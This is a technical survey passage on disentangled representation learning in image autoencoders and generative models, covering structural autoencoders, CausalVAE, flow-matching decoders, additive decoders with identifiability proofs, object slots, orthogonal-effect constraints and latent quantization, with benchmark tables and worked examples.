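In *Structure by Architecture*, Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2023) keep the ordering by depth but apply it only to the decoder. Their structural autoencoder has an ordinary encoder and no penalty on the latent values, so training minimises reconstruction error alone.

The decoder starts from a feature map S₀, a grid of learned numbers that is the same for every image. It splits the latent vector into segments U₁, U₂ and so on, and updates the map once per segment:

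Sᵢ = fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁, Uᵢ).

In each update, a small network with three hidden layers turns the segment into a scale α and a shift β for each channel of the map. The decoder replaces every value v in that channel with αv + β, using the same two numbers at every pixel, and then applies ordinary convolutional layers. Suppose a channel holds 2 inside the square and 0 outside. A scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.1 change these to 3.1 and 0.1. The square stands out more but stays in the same place. Moving it would take further convolutions, and few remain after a late segment enters.

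Two design details make the segments more likely to take on separate roles. Each segment has its own network, so two segments are unlikely to change the map in the same way. Every scale also starts near 1 and every shift near 0, so a segment has almost no effect until training changes these values. In the largest version, some of the twelve units never came to affect the images.

Leeb and colleagues interpret this decoder as a structural causal model, which describes how variables arise from their causes. Each variable gets its value from an equation

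Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes, or parents, and the noise Uᵢ for everything else that affects it. Arrows drawn from causes to effects form no loops, and the noises are independent of one another. An intervention, such as fixing one variable by hand, changes its equation and leaves the others as they were. In the structural decoder, each feature map has one parent, the map before it. This chain can still represent any loop-free graph if the maps are large enough to carry all the earlier values along.

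The latent units correspond to the noise variables, which helps when a red lamp at the edge of the scene tints the coloured square. The square's position enters the decoder first, so the decoder can compute the lamp's effect from it. The later unit then only needs to encode the square's paint colour, rather than a mixture of paint and lamplight.

### Making new images by recombining old ones

Unlike a VAE, the structural autoencoder has no prescribed distribution for drawing new latent values, so Leeb and colleagues use hybrid sampling. They encode 128 random training images and store the latent vectors. To make a new vector, they take the first segment from one randomly chosen stored vector, the second from another, and so on, and decode the combination.

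Three stored vectors with two segments each give 3² = 9 combinations, six of them new. With 128 vectors and twelve one-unit segments, the number rises to 128¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵. The preprint of *Structure by Architecture* (Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2020) explains that segments with several units stay whole, because mixing units within a segment would destroy what they encode together. Six segments therefore give 128⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹² vectors, and four give 128⁴ ≈ 268 million.

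These numbers count latent vectors, many of which may decode to almost the same picture, and they don't measure image quality. If two segments are correlated in the training data, hybrid sampling produces pairs of values that never occurred together in training, which makes the images worse. A VAE's prescribed distribution can cover regions where no training image lies. This second problem was usually worse in these experiments, and even the VAEs generally produced better images with hybrid sampling than from their own distributions.

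### Twelve, six and four segments

The main comparison used 3D-Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered images of an object in a room. Six factors vary independently: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. All models had twelve latent units. The most informative control kept the scale-and-shift layers but gave each of them the whole latent vector. The table shows the DCI disentanglement and mutual information gap scores from both versions of the paper.

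| Model | DCI, preprint | DCI, published | Gap, preprint | Gap, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, 12 segments | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.586 | 0.537 |
| Structural, 6 segments | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.133 | 0.225 |
| Structural, 4 segments | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.218 | 0.209 |
| Ladder, 12 rungs | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 0.553 |
| Ladder, 6 rungs | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Ladder, 4 rungs | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
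| VAE | 0.441 | 0.314 | 0.252 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| Unsplit control | 0.272 | 0.299 | 0.046 | 0.062 |

The unsplit control scored no better than an ordinary autoencoder, so the high scores come from the split rather than from the scale-and-shift layers alone. The drop in scores from twelve segments to four is harder to interpret, because both scores are measured on single units and so fall when there is mixing within a segment.

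The published figures are less favourable to the twelve-segment model than the preprint's, though it still has the highest DCI score. The ladder model still leads on the mutual information gap, but by 0.016 instead of 0.076. Splitting factors between units would lower the mutual information gap without lowering DCI disentanglement. It should also lower completeness, but the preprint reports higher completeness for the structural model (0.900) than for the ladder model (0.832). Duplication is a possible explanation. If two units both encode the wall's hue, the mutual information gap shrinks, but completeness can stay high because a predictor can use just one of them.

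MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, was harder. The twelve-segment model's DCI score was 0.642 on simple renderings, 0.411 on realistic ones and 0.374 on real photographs. The twelve-rung ladder scored 0.414, 0.220 and 0.291. But the published comparison leaves out the smaller ladders. In the preprint, a six-rung ladder scored 0.410 on the photographs, higher than any structural model in either version of the paper. For the VAEs with extra penalties, Leeb and colleagues picked the penalty strength with the lowest validation loss, which may not give the best disentanglement.

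CelebA has no ground-truth factors to score against. In a model with 32 latent units split into sixteen segments, swapping the first quarter of the units between photographs mostly changed expression. Swapping the second quarter changed orientation and facial features, the third changed hairstyle, and the last changed colours. Leeb and colleagues call this "diffuse" disentanglement and say the architecture is too weak to give each factor its own unit. The unsplit control produced the best hybrid samples of any model, although hybrid sampling is meant to favour independent segments. Leeb and colleagues suggest that 32 numbers are so few for a face that a decoder with access to all of them at every layer gained more in detail than it lost by ignoring correlations.

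They also tested a factor value that was missing from training. After training on 3D-Shapes without balls, the models drew a ball as a familiar shape, such as a cylinder. Retraining only the encoder on the full data reduced the twelve-segment model's error on balls from 13.2 to 7.7 (mean squared error times 1,000), while retraining only the decoder reduced it to 0.42. The ordinary autoencoder behaved similarly, so splitting the decoder did not help it draw unfamiliar shapes.

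### Factors at the same depth, and arrows that point the wrong way

Depth can't separate factors that need the same amount of computation. In 3D-Shapes, the hues of the floor, wall and object are equally close to the pixels, so the depth assumption doesn't explain why they would end up in different units. The twelve-segment model still scored 0.974, so something besides depth must have separated them. The separate networks and the neutral starting values are likely candidates, but no experiment tests them individually.

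*From Core to Detail* (2026) orders latent units by entropy instead of depth. On dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, its best setting matched the mutual information gap of the best VAE, with a tenth of the variation between random seeds. Its DCI score was lower, however.

Ordering factors by depth can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a game first picks a background colour and then usually draws a fish on blue and a deer on green. Colour is the cause, but shape takes more computation to draw, so a structural decoder could take in shape first and infer the likely background from it. This decoder would fit the images equally well, but changing its shape unit from fish to deer would also turn the background green, whereas replacing the fish in the game would leave the background blue. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that without supervision the learned structure need not match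 the true one, consistent with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. They also note that if the model omits some causal variables, the remaining noise variables are generally dependent. Hybrid sampling would then combine values that do not occur together.

### Wiring in causes and effects

If the causal graph is known, one can build it into the network. CausalGAN requires the graph in advance, but a later model, *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), learns it from labels for each factor. One example in the paper is a swinging pendulum under a movable light. The pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the position and length of the shadow, so the four factors are not independent.

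Its encoder first produces independent noises ε, one per concept. A causal layer then turns them into the latent values z:

z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The entry in row j and column i of the matrix A measures how strongly concept j affects concept i. Training penalises loops in the graph, fits A to predict the labels from one another, and pulls each zᵢ towards the label of concept i, so the labels determine which unit holds which concept. A second layer recomputes each concept from its parents alone, using a mildly nonlinear function, before the decoder generates the image.

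As an invented example, suppose the learned equation for the shadow's position is z₃ = 0.8z₁ − 0.5z₂ + ε₃, with the pendulum at z₁ = 1, the light at z₂ = 2 and ε₃ = 0.1. The shadow is then at −0.1. Moving the light to 0 moves the shadow to 0.9, but setting the shadow to 0 by hand changes neither the light nor the pendulum, so it can produce a picture that never occurs in the training data.

In CausalVAE, the unit for the shadow encodes the shadow's position, whereas the corresponding unit in a structural autoencoder would encode only what the light and pendulum leave undetermined. If they determine the shadow completely, the unit would have nothing to encode, and reconstruction gives no reason to reserve it. To dedicate a unit to the shadow, CausalVAE needs labels for every concept. Its causal layer is also linear, which Yang and colleagues describe as a simplification. *FlexCausal* (2026)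 allows nonlinear effects and gives each concept a block of units, but it also uses labels.

A wrong graph would still allow good reconstructions. If the graph lacked the arrow from light to shadow, the encoder could put the light's effect into the noise ε₃. That noise would then depend on the light, contrary to the model's assumption, and moving the light would not move the shadow.

### A small network for each factor

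*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate input for each factor but does not order the inputs by depth. Its encoder reduces an image to 20 numbers. Each number passes through its own small network, which has layers of 64, 128 and 16 units and shares no weights with the others, and becomes a token, a list of 16 numbers. The encoder comes from EncDiff, a 2024 diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

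The decoder uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually moves it towards an image in a pretrained network's compressed form. In training, the decoder receives a mixture (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁ of noise z₀ and a compressed image z₁, with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. Several layers use cross-attention, in which each location in the decoder's feature map takes a weighted average of the tokens, so every factor is available at all of these layers.

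The networks are separate because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. If all 20 numbers went through the same network, a value of 0.3 for hue and a value of 0.3 for size would give identical tokens, and the decoder could not distinguish them.

Chi and colleagues also divide the predicted direction among the tokens at each location and penalise overlap between the shares. One network computes the whole direction from all the tokens before this division, unlike a decoder that draws separate parts and adds them up. The penalty suits some factors poorly, because an object's shape and colour affect the same pixels.

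The table compares DCI disentanglement across models including EncDiff, DyGA (a 2025 diffusion model) and β-TCVAE (the total-correlation method of Chen and colleagues). Cars3D contains rendered cars, and the MPI3D column refers to that dataset's simple renderings.

| Model | Cars3D | 3D-Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, full model | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 0.448 | 0.946 | 0.637 |
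| Without cross-attention | 0.308 | 0.684 | 0.440 |
| EncDiff | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| DyGA | 0.414 | 0.938 | 0.627 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |

On 3D-Shapes, the full model's lead over EncDiff is much smaller than the variation between runs, which is about 0.03 for each model. Its lead is clearest on Cars3D. Replacing cross-attention with adaptive group normalisation, another way of feeding the factors into the decoder, reduced performance the most. The reported experiments don't include a version with one shared network for all factors, so they don't show how much the separate networks contribute.

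The structural autoencoder's published score on 3D-Shapes, 0.974, is almost the same as the flow model's, but the scores come from different evaluations, and β-TCVAE scored 0.410 in one and 0.613 in the other. A second flow model, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), was competitive on Cars3D, but the earlier diffusion models still scored higher on 3D-Shapes.

The user has to choose the number of tokens in advance. With five tokens for the six factors of 3D-Shapes, the flow model's DCI score was 0.710, compared with 0.973 with ten. On MPI3D, which has seven factors, going from ten tokens to thirty raised disentanglement from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness from 0.609 to 0.573. Individual tokens became more specific, but the information about each factor spread over more of them. Cars3D has only three factors, yet the score there rose from 0.195 with five tokens to 0.582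 with thirty, so a user who knew the number of factors still wouldn't know how many tokens to provide.

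## Decoders that add up separate parts, and object slots

An additive decoder gives each block of latent units its own decoder, which draws a full-size picture from that block alone, and then adds the pictures together. This prevents units in one block from changing the effect of units in another, which can happen when units are fed into different layers of a single decoder, because they all act on the same feature map. In a scene with two balls, one decoder can draw the first ball and another the second.

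In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove that if the data arise as such a sum, an additive model that reproduces them perfectly must keep the balls in separate blocks. The proof requires further conditions but no labels, and it allows the factors to depend on one another.

### What a sum can draw

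An additive decoder has the form

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B),

where z_B holds the values in block B and f_B draws a picture from them. Lachapelle and colleagues show that this is equivalent to requiring every second derivative that mixes two blocks to be zero. In other words, the change in a pixel when one ball moves does not depend on where the other ball is. In 2020, William Peebles and co-workers had trained ordinary decoders with a penalty on such mixed derivatives. They found that it could separate factors in images of simple objects, but offered no proof.

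An additive decoder cannot put the coloured square's position and colour in separate blocks, because changing the colour affects only the pixels the square covers, and those depend on its position. It can represent two squares that never overlap with two blocks, each holding one square's position and colour. An additive decoder therefore mainly separates objects from one another and leaves each object's properties mixed. It can do more if a known function turns the data into a sum. For example, if each pixel is a product of positive numbers, one from each block, taking logarithms gives a sum to which the proof applies.

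### From a perfect copy to separate blocks

Suppose that two balls can each move only up and down, and that their heights z₁ and z₂ produce the image f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). A trained model has two latent units, u₁ and u₂, and an additive decoder g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂). Each image has one pair of true heights and one pair of learned values, so we can write the heights as functions of the learned values, z₁ = v₁(u₁, u₂) and z₂ = v₂(u₁, u₂). If the model reproduces every training image perfectly, then

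f₁(v₁(u₁, u₂)) + f₂(v₂(u₁, u₂)) = g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂).

The rest of the argument asks what the functions v₁ and v₂ can look like.

1. Differentiate both sides with respect to u₁ and then u₂. The right-hand side becomes zero, because neither of its terms contains both units.
2. On the left, the chain rule gives f₁′ · ∂²v₁/∂u₁∂u₂ + f₁″ · (∂v₁/∂u₁)(∂v₁/∂u₂), plus the same expression for the second ball. Here f₁′ and f₁″ are whole images: the first and second derivatives of the picture as the first ball rises. The quantities that multiply them are single numbers, the same for every pixel.
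3. Assume that the four images f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted sum of them can then be zero only if every weight is zero. In particular, (∂v₁/∂u₁)(∂v₁/∂u₂) = 0, and the same holds for v₂.
4. At any given point, the height of each ball therefore responds to at most one latent unit. The two heights cannot both respond to the same unit, because the other unit would then have no effect and the map between heights and latent values would not be invertible. So each unit carries one ball, at least locally.
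5. The assignment could still differ between parts of the support. But the derivatives change continuously, so the units could only swap roles at a point where the map stops being invertible. If the support is connected, meaning that a continuous path through it joins any two combinations of heights, no swap can happen.

The last step also assumes that each ball's picture is different at every height. Without this assumption, a unit could depend on only one ball within each small region of the support and still depend on the other ball when distant regions are compared.

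Lachapelle and colleagues call the condition in step 3 sufficient nonlinearity. If a block has several units, the condition also covers the second derivatives that mix units within the block. Two balls that move both sideways and up and down require ten independent images: two first derivatives and three second derivatives for each ball. A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, far more than the ten needed for ten images to be independent. The group checked the condition numerically for a smooth version of the two-ball scene in which only the heights vary. They scaled the four derivative images to length 1 and computed the volume they span, which is 0 if the images are dependent and 1 if they are all perpendicular. The volume never fell below about 0.97.

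The guarantee does not determine which coordinates a block uses for a ball's position, so they could run along two diagonals. The background also need not belong to any particular block, because one decoder may add a fixed picture that another subtracts. The theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously, that the model has as many latent units as there are factors, and that the user has divided the units into blocks of the right sizes.

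### Why a linear process fails

In a linear process, x = Az, each factor just sets the strength of a fixed image. With two factors, x = z₁a + z₂b, where a and b are the columns of A. The rotated code from the coloured square, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, gives

x = u₁(a + b)/√2 + u₂(b − a)/√2.

This is again a sum of one picture per unit, and it reproduces every image perfectly, even though each unit mixes both factors. The second derivatives of a linear process are zero, so the four images in step 3 cannot be independent. A proof without the nonlinearity condition would contradict the old result that Gaussian factors in a linear model are not identifiable.

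Some nonlinear processes fail too. One example is a hypothetical image with three pixels, whose values are z₁, z₂ and z₁² + z₂². In the rotated code, the third pixel is u₁² + u₂², so the decoder is still additive. If z₁² and z₂² have separate pixels instead, the decoder is no longer additive in the rotated code, because z₁² = (u₁ − u₂)²/2 contains the product u₁u₂, which can't be written as a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂. So each factor must have its own nonlinear effect on the data. Moving balls easily meet this condition, because each one brightens and darkens different pixels as it passes.

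### Two balls and a missing quarter

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of two balls. In the first data set, the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half of the picture. Plotted against each other, the two heights have an L-shaped support, a square without its upper right quarter. In the second data set, the balls moved both vertically and horizontally. The researchers drew the positions either independently or so that the first ball's position determined whether the second appeared in the top left or the bottom right quarter.

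They trained an additive and an ordinary decoder ten times on each data set, using reconstruction error alone. Their latent matching score extends the mean correlation coefficient to blocks, with 100 as a perfect score. They computed it from rank correlations for heights and, for two-dimensional positions, from the share of the variation in a ball's position that a regression tree can predict from the block. An ordinary decoder has no blocks, so they tried every way of dividing its four units into two pairs and reported the best score.

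| Data | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights, L-shaped support | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights, only combinations missing from training | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Positions, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Positions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reproduced the training images with very small errors, so reconstruction quality does not explain the gap. The additive model had a separate full-size decoder for each ball, so it had about twice as many decoder weights, but the ordinary decoder was evidently large enough for these images.

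The additive decoders' average scores fall short of 100 mainly because of a few unlucky initializations. In most runs on heights and on independent positions, separation was nearly perfect. In the worst run on independent positions, the model reconstructed the images badly, so the theorem did not apply. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction and does not establish how often training will achieve it. In the worst run on heights, the learned values fell into disconnected regions, although the true support was connected.

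The additive decoder also correctly drew both balls in the upper half, although no training image showed this. Each part had learned to draw its own ball at every height from images that had, for instance, the first ball at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, or the reverse. Adding the two high balls gives the missing image. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, because it covers every combination of block values that occur separately in training. They prove that it follows from the same conditions. Each learned part differs from a true part only by a fixed image, and these fixed images cancel in the sum.

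Separate latent units alone would not guarantee that a decoder draws new combinations correctly. An ordinary decoder could have one unit for each ball on all the training images and still draw anything when both balls are high, because no training image shows that combination. Some new combinations also make no sense. If two balls on a line occur at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1), the extended support also includes (1, 1), where both would occupy the same place.

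Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but restrict the images the decoder can produce. With four blocks of one unit each, the theorem would guarantee recovery of every coordinate of the two balls. But it would also require each ball's image to be the sum of one image that depends on its horizontal position and another that depends on its height, and a ball's image can't be split that way. A decoder with a single block for all the units can produce any scene, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about separation. Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the right division from data.

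### Scenes that are not sums

Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, breaks the additive assumption. Suppose ball A has brightness 0.6, ball B has brightness 0.8 and the background is black. Where B covers A, a camera records 0.8, but adding the two balls gives 1.4. The decoder for A cannot remove the hidden pixels, because it has no information about B. Lachapelle and colleagues left out all images with overlapping balls, so their experiments do not show what an additive model learns from such scenes. A model could still reconstruct these scenes perfectly if one block had enough units to describe both balls and draw the whole picture, but the blocks would then no longer separate the balls.

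Reflections cause a similar problem. If a shiny cube never moves, the decoder for a nearby cylinder can draw both the cylinder and its reflection in the cube. Once the cube moves, the reflection's position depends on both objects, so neither decoder can draw it alone.

The theorem also assumes that the factors can be recovered from each image, which is not true when objects are indistinguishable. If two identical red balls swap places, the image stays the same, so no encoder can determine which ball is the first. This case is common in practice.

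The blocks can swap roles if the support is disconnected. Suppose a left and a right ball are always both low or both high, with nothing in between. The first decoder could draw the left ball for low values and the right ball for high ones, while the second did the opposite. Together they would reproduce every training image correctly, but they would draw two left balls if the first block's value were low and the second's high. When Lachapelle and colleagues restricted one ball to the top and bottom quarters of the picture, the additive decoder's matching score was lower than with a connected support.

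### Masks and slots

Models for scenes with several objects usually handle occlusion with masks. Each block, here called a slot, produces a picture of its object and a score for every pixel. The decoder turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 across slots:

f(z) = Σ_B m_B(z) ⊙ f_obj(z_B), with m_B = exp(a(z_B)) / Σ_B′ exp(a(z_B′)).

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and a(z_B) is the list of scores for slot B. Suppose ball A has a score of 2 at some pixel and ball B has a score of 0. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the pixel has brightness 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.62. If B moves in front and its score rises to 4, the weights reverse and the brightness becomes 0.78. Ball A now contributes much less, although its slot has not changed.

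A masked decoder is not additive because its weights depend on all the slots, so the theorem does not apply to it. Lachapelle and colleagues regard additive decoders as an approximation that may partly explain why masked ones succeed. Their theory also assumes a fixed number of objects, while many slot models let the number vary from image to image.

Many models draw each object with the spatial broadcast decoder, which Nicholas Watters and co-workers introduced in 2019. It copies the slot's values to every position of a grid, appends the coordinates of that position, and applies convolutional layers. The network can then determine whether the object is at a given pixel just by comparing the pixel's coordinates with the position encoded in the slot. The model applies the same network to every slot, so a ball looks the same whichever slot describes it.

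Slot Attention, from a 2020 paper by Francesco Locatello and co-workers, is a way of filling the slots. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder computes a list of features for each location in the image, including information about where the location is.
2. The model draws starting values for all the slots from one learned distribution, so no slot has a role in advance.
3. Each location compares its features with every slot and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The slots therefore compete for locations.
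4. Each slot takes the weighted average of the features it has won, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. The model repeats the comparison and update, typically three times, and passes the slots to the decoder.

Training minimises only the reconstruction error, so a ball may occupy the second slot in one image and the fourth in the next. Each slot is dedicated to one object within an image, but not to the same object across images. This suits scenes with identical objects, because the objects need no fixed order. However, a user who wants to move a particular ball has to find its slot in each image.

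### How complex an interaction may be

Jack Brady and co-workers published a guarantee for object models in 2023. Their compositional decoders let each pixel respond to only one slot at a time, although a different slot may control the pixel after the objects move. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that every compositional decoder with continuous second derivatives is additive. Like other additive decoders, these cannot represent occlusion, where a pixel passes from one object to another. Lachapelle and colleagues also give an additive decoder that is not compositional, so additivity is the less restrictive assumption among decoders this smooth. Brady's theorem requires only continuous first derivatives, so neither result replaces the other.

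A later theory places both in one series. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, start from the observation that the parts of one thing usually depend on each other more intricately than separate things do. One can move a car without changing the street, but moving only its front half destroys the car. Yet separate things can interact in simpler ways, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube. The paper measures the complexity of an interaction by the derivatives of the generating process:

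| Highest order allowed between slots | Condition | Example of a pixel that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pixel responds to two slots at the same point | z₁² |
| 1 | Second derivatives that mix slots are zero | z₁² + z₂² |
| 2 | Third derivatives that mix slots are zero | z₁² + z₂² + z₁z₂ |

The principle, interaction asymmetry, requires that for some order n, different slots interact at most at order n, and no slot can be split into two parts that also interact at most at order n. The second condition prevents a slot from holding two separate objects, which the first alone would allow. For slots with a single unit and n = 1, the second condition requires a nonzero second derivative, which again excludes linear processes.

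Brady and colleagues prove, under additional assumptions, that a model meeting these conditions separates the slots and handles new combinations of slot values. Compositional decoders correspond to n = 0 and additive ones to n = 1. The group proves the result for n up to 2 and conjectures that the same method works for higher n, although the calculations become very long.

Order 2 allows one object to scale the effect of another, but only in proportion, and occlusion usually needs a higher order. If the brightness of a pixel on ball A is h(z_A), and ball B covers a fraction m(z_B) of it, the visible part of A is h(z_A)(1 − m(z_B)). Its third derivatives contain the product h″m′, which is zero only if h is a straight line or m is constant. The proofs for n = 2 therefore cover more scenes than sums do, but they don't cover occlusion in general. Whether they cover a reflection depends on how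 the light changes as the objects move.

Brady and colleagues derive two training goals from the theory. The model should use no more latent capacity than necessary, and its decoder should limit interactions between slots. They use a VAE loss for the first goal. For the second, they use a Transformer decoder, which computes each pixel from a weighted mixture of the slots, and add a penalty on the weights to discourage interactions. If all of a pixel's weight is on one slot, the contents of the other slots hardly affect that pixel. The penalty controls interactions only approximately, because the weights themselves depend on the slots.

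The experiments used Sprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, and CLEVR6, which has rendered scenes of up to six solid objects. The Transformer separated objects better with the penalty than without it. With the penalty, it performed comparably to models with Slot Attention and spatial broadcast decoders, which build in more assumptions about objects. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The results suggest that a general-purpose network can learn to separate simple objects if training limits how they interact, but the experiments did not test the more complex interactions that the theory was meant to allow.

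### Object slots and pretrained segmentation models

Photographs are harder for slot models than rendered shapes, partly because a model can reduce its reconstruction error by getting textures right even if its slots don't correspond to objects. Some slot models are therefore trained to reproduce the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of pixels. Segmentation models learn to separate objects more directly, by training on object masks. Meta's Segment Anything Model, released in 2023, learned from more than a billion masks and can outline objects in photographs unlike its training images.

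In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Alexander Rubinstein and co-workers compared slot methods with using pretrained segmentation models to cut out each object and then encoding the objects separately. They reported that the segmentation approach was better at finding objects in unfamiliar images and gave better classifications when the background was misleading. They concluded that the goal of separating objects had largely been achieved without slots.

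The segmentation models have one advantage in this comparison, because their training data include masks made with human help, whereas slot models can learn from images alone. A segmentation mask marks an object's pixels but contains no latent values that a decoder could change to redraw the object elsewhere or complete its hidden side. The 2025 results leave little reason to train slots from scratch to find objects in photographs, but segmentation is only the first step in building a decoder whose blocks control separate objects.

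### Effects at right angles

Even a perfect slot leaves the properties of its object mixed together. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, propose a restriction on the generating process that can separate them. It requires the effects of different factors on the image to be orthogonal:

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j.

This product is computed by changing each factor slightly on its own, multiplying the two resulting image changes pixel by pixel, and adding up the results. For a coloured square on a black background, moving the square to the right brightens its leading edge and darkens its trailing edge, while changing its colour affects both edges equally. The two edges' contributions cancel, so the effects are orthogonal. Position and colour therefore meet this condition, even though they cannot be separate blocks of an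 additive decoder.

The rotated code usually fails this condition. The product for its two mixed units is half the difference between the squared sizes of the colour effect and the position effect, so the code passes only if the two effects are exactly the same size. In that case the rotated units are orthogonal too, and another criterion is needed to choose between the codes.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ball on a playing field. One can describe its position by two coordinates along the sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. In either description, small changes to the two values move the ball in perpendicular directions. But on a rectangular field, every combination of the two coordinates can occur, whereas the largest distances occur only toward the corners. The second assumption is therefore that every combination of factor values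 is possible. Factors can still be correlated, as long as no combination is ruled out. Altitude and temperature, for example, meet this assumption if the data include heated rooms on mountains.

This second assumption is stricter than the corresponding one for additive decoders, which allow an L-shaped support. The paper summarises its result as needing only orthogonal effects and freely combinable factors, but the proof also requires the factors to have a bounded range and the process to be invertible and analytic, meaning that its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. The proof also rules out what the paper calls purely joint variation.

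To see what this last assumption does, compare two models that fit the same data. At every point, a rotation R relates the directions in which their factors change the image. The proof shows that R is constant and merely reorders the factors, possibly reversing some of them:

1. After rescaling, the factor values of both models fill a box. The map between the models takes the faces of one box to faces of the other, so on each face it fixes one of the directions in R.
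2. Several faces meet along an edge. Together they fix all the directions, so along each edge R only reorders or reverses factors and stays constant.
3. At a corner, R therefore does not change when any one factor varies alone. The assumption about joint variation then implies that it does not change when several factors vary together.
4. Since R is analytic, it must be constant throughout the box.

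Step 3 would fail for a rotation whose angle grows like u₁u₂, because the angle is zero along both edges that meet at (0, 0) but not inside the box. Simon and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would belong to none of them. One cannot check this assumption on a data set, because it involves comparing all the models in the chosen class.

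They also treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, which can conflict with the factors a person has in mind. Suppose a program draws a bright bar from the position of its left edge and its width. Moving the left edge at constant width shifts both ends, and changing the width shifts the right end, so the two effects overlap at the right end and are not orthogonal. The effects of centre position and width are orthogonal, because moving the centre darkens one end and brightens the other, while widening the bar brightens both. A penalty on non-orthogonal effects would therefore pull the model towards encoding the centre, even though the program uses the left edge.

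The paper's theorem is compatible with the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues because the theorem restricts the generating process, though the paper presents it as a challenge to that result.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalising flows, which are invertible networks that give the exact probability of each example. They trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, and penalised non-orthogonal effects in half of the models. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those trained without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The penalty made recovery much better and often nearly perfect, whether or not the factors were independent. However, all the data had orthogonal effects and freely combinable factors, so the experiment does not show what happens when these assumptions are false.

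Simon and colleagues ran a second experiment to investigate why VAEs often separate factors to some extent, which independence alone cannot explain. In a standard VAE, the distribution of latent values for each image has no correlation between units, and Patrik Reizinger and co-workers showed in 2022 that this encourages orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues replaced this distribution in a β-VAE with a more flexible one that allows correlations, and kept the rest of the model the same. Averaged over ten runs, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.188 to 0.098 on dSprites and from 0.535 to 0.184 on 3D-Shapes. The result supports their explanation, although a more flexible distribution could also affect training in other ways.

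The penalty in the flow experiments requires the derivative of every output with respect to every factor. This is manageable for nine factors but takes a lot of computation for large images, and Simon and colleagues list how to enforce orthogonality efficiently at that scale as an open problem.

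## Units limited to a few values or to non-negative activity

Limiting the latent units can also favour one factor per unit, even if the decoder can combine the units in any way. One limit lets each unit take only a few values. Another, drawn from biology, is that activity cannot be negative and uses energy. Both limits make a code depend on the directions of its axes, so a rotated code may no longer work as well.

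### Rounding each unit to a short list

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) give each latent unit its own codebook, a short list of the numbers it can take. The encoder computes a real number for the unit, and the model replaces it with the nearest number on the list. With a codebook of −1, −0.3, 0.4 and 1, an encoder output of 0.55 becomes 0.4. Ten units with eight values each allow 8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion combinations, although the codebooks contain only 80 numbers in total.

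Rounding complicates training because a tiny change to 0.55 still gives 0.4, so the gradient is zero. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The decoder receives the rounded value, but the backward pass skips the rounding step and gives the encoder the decoder's gradient at 0.4. Because this provides no gradient for the codebook, a second loss moves the codebook entry 0.4 towards 0.55, and a third moves the encoder's output towards 0.4. Hsu and colleagues give both losses small weights so that the model can still reorganise its codes. They also use unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights, which favours simple encoders and decoders.

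Suppose the coloured square has eight positions and eight colours, each numbered 0 to 7, and the model has two units that can each take eight values. The two units have 64 possible codes, just enough for the 64 images. The discrete version of the rotated code, which uses the sum and the difference of position and colour, doesn't fit because the sum and the difference each take 15 values.

Other mixtures do fit. For example, one unit could hold the position, and the other the remainder when position plus colour is divided by 8. If all 64 images are equally common, these units are even independent of each other. But each value of the second unit would stand for a different colour at each position, so the decoder would need eight rules for turning that value into a colour, instead of the single rule it could use in every image if the unit held only colour. Weight decay is meant to penalise the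 more complicated decoder enough that training avoids it.

Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest map from such codes to images will be close to the true generating process. They have not proved this, and they say they lack a formal understanding of why the method works so well.

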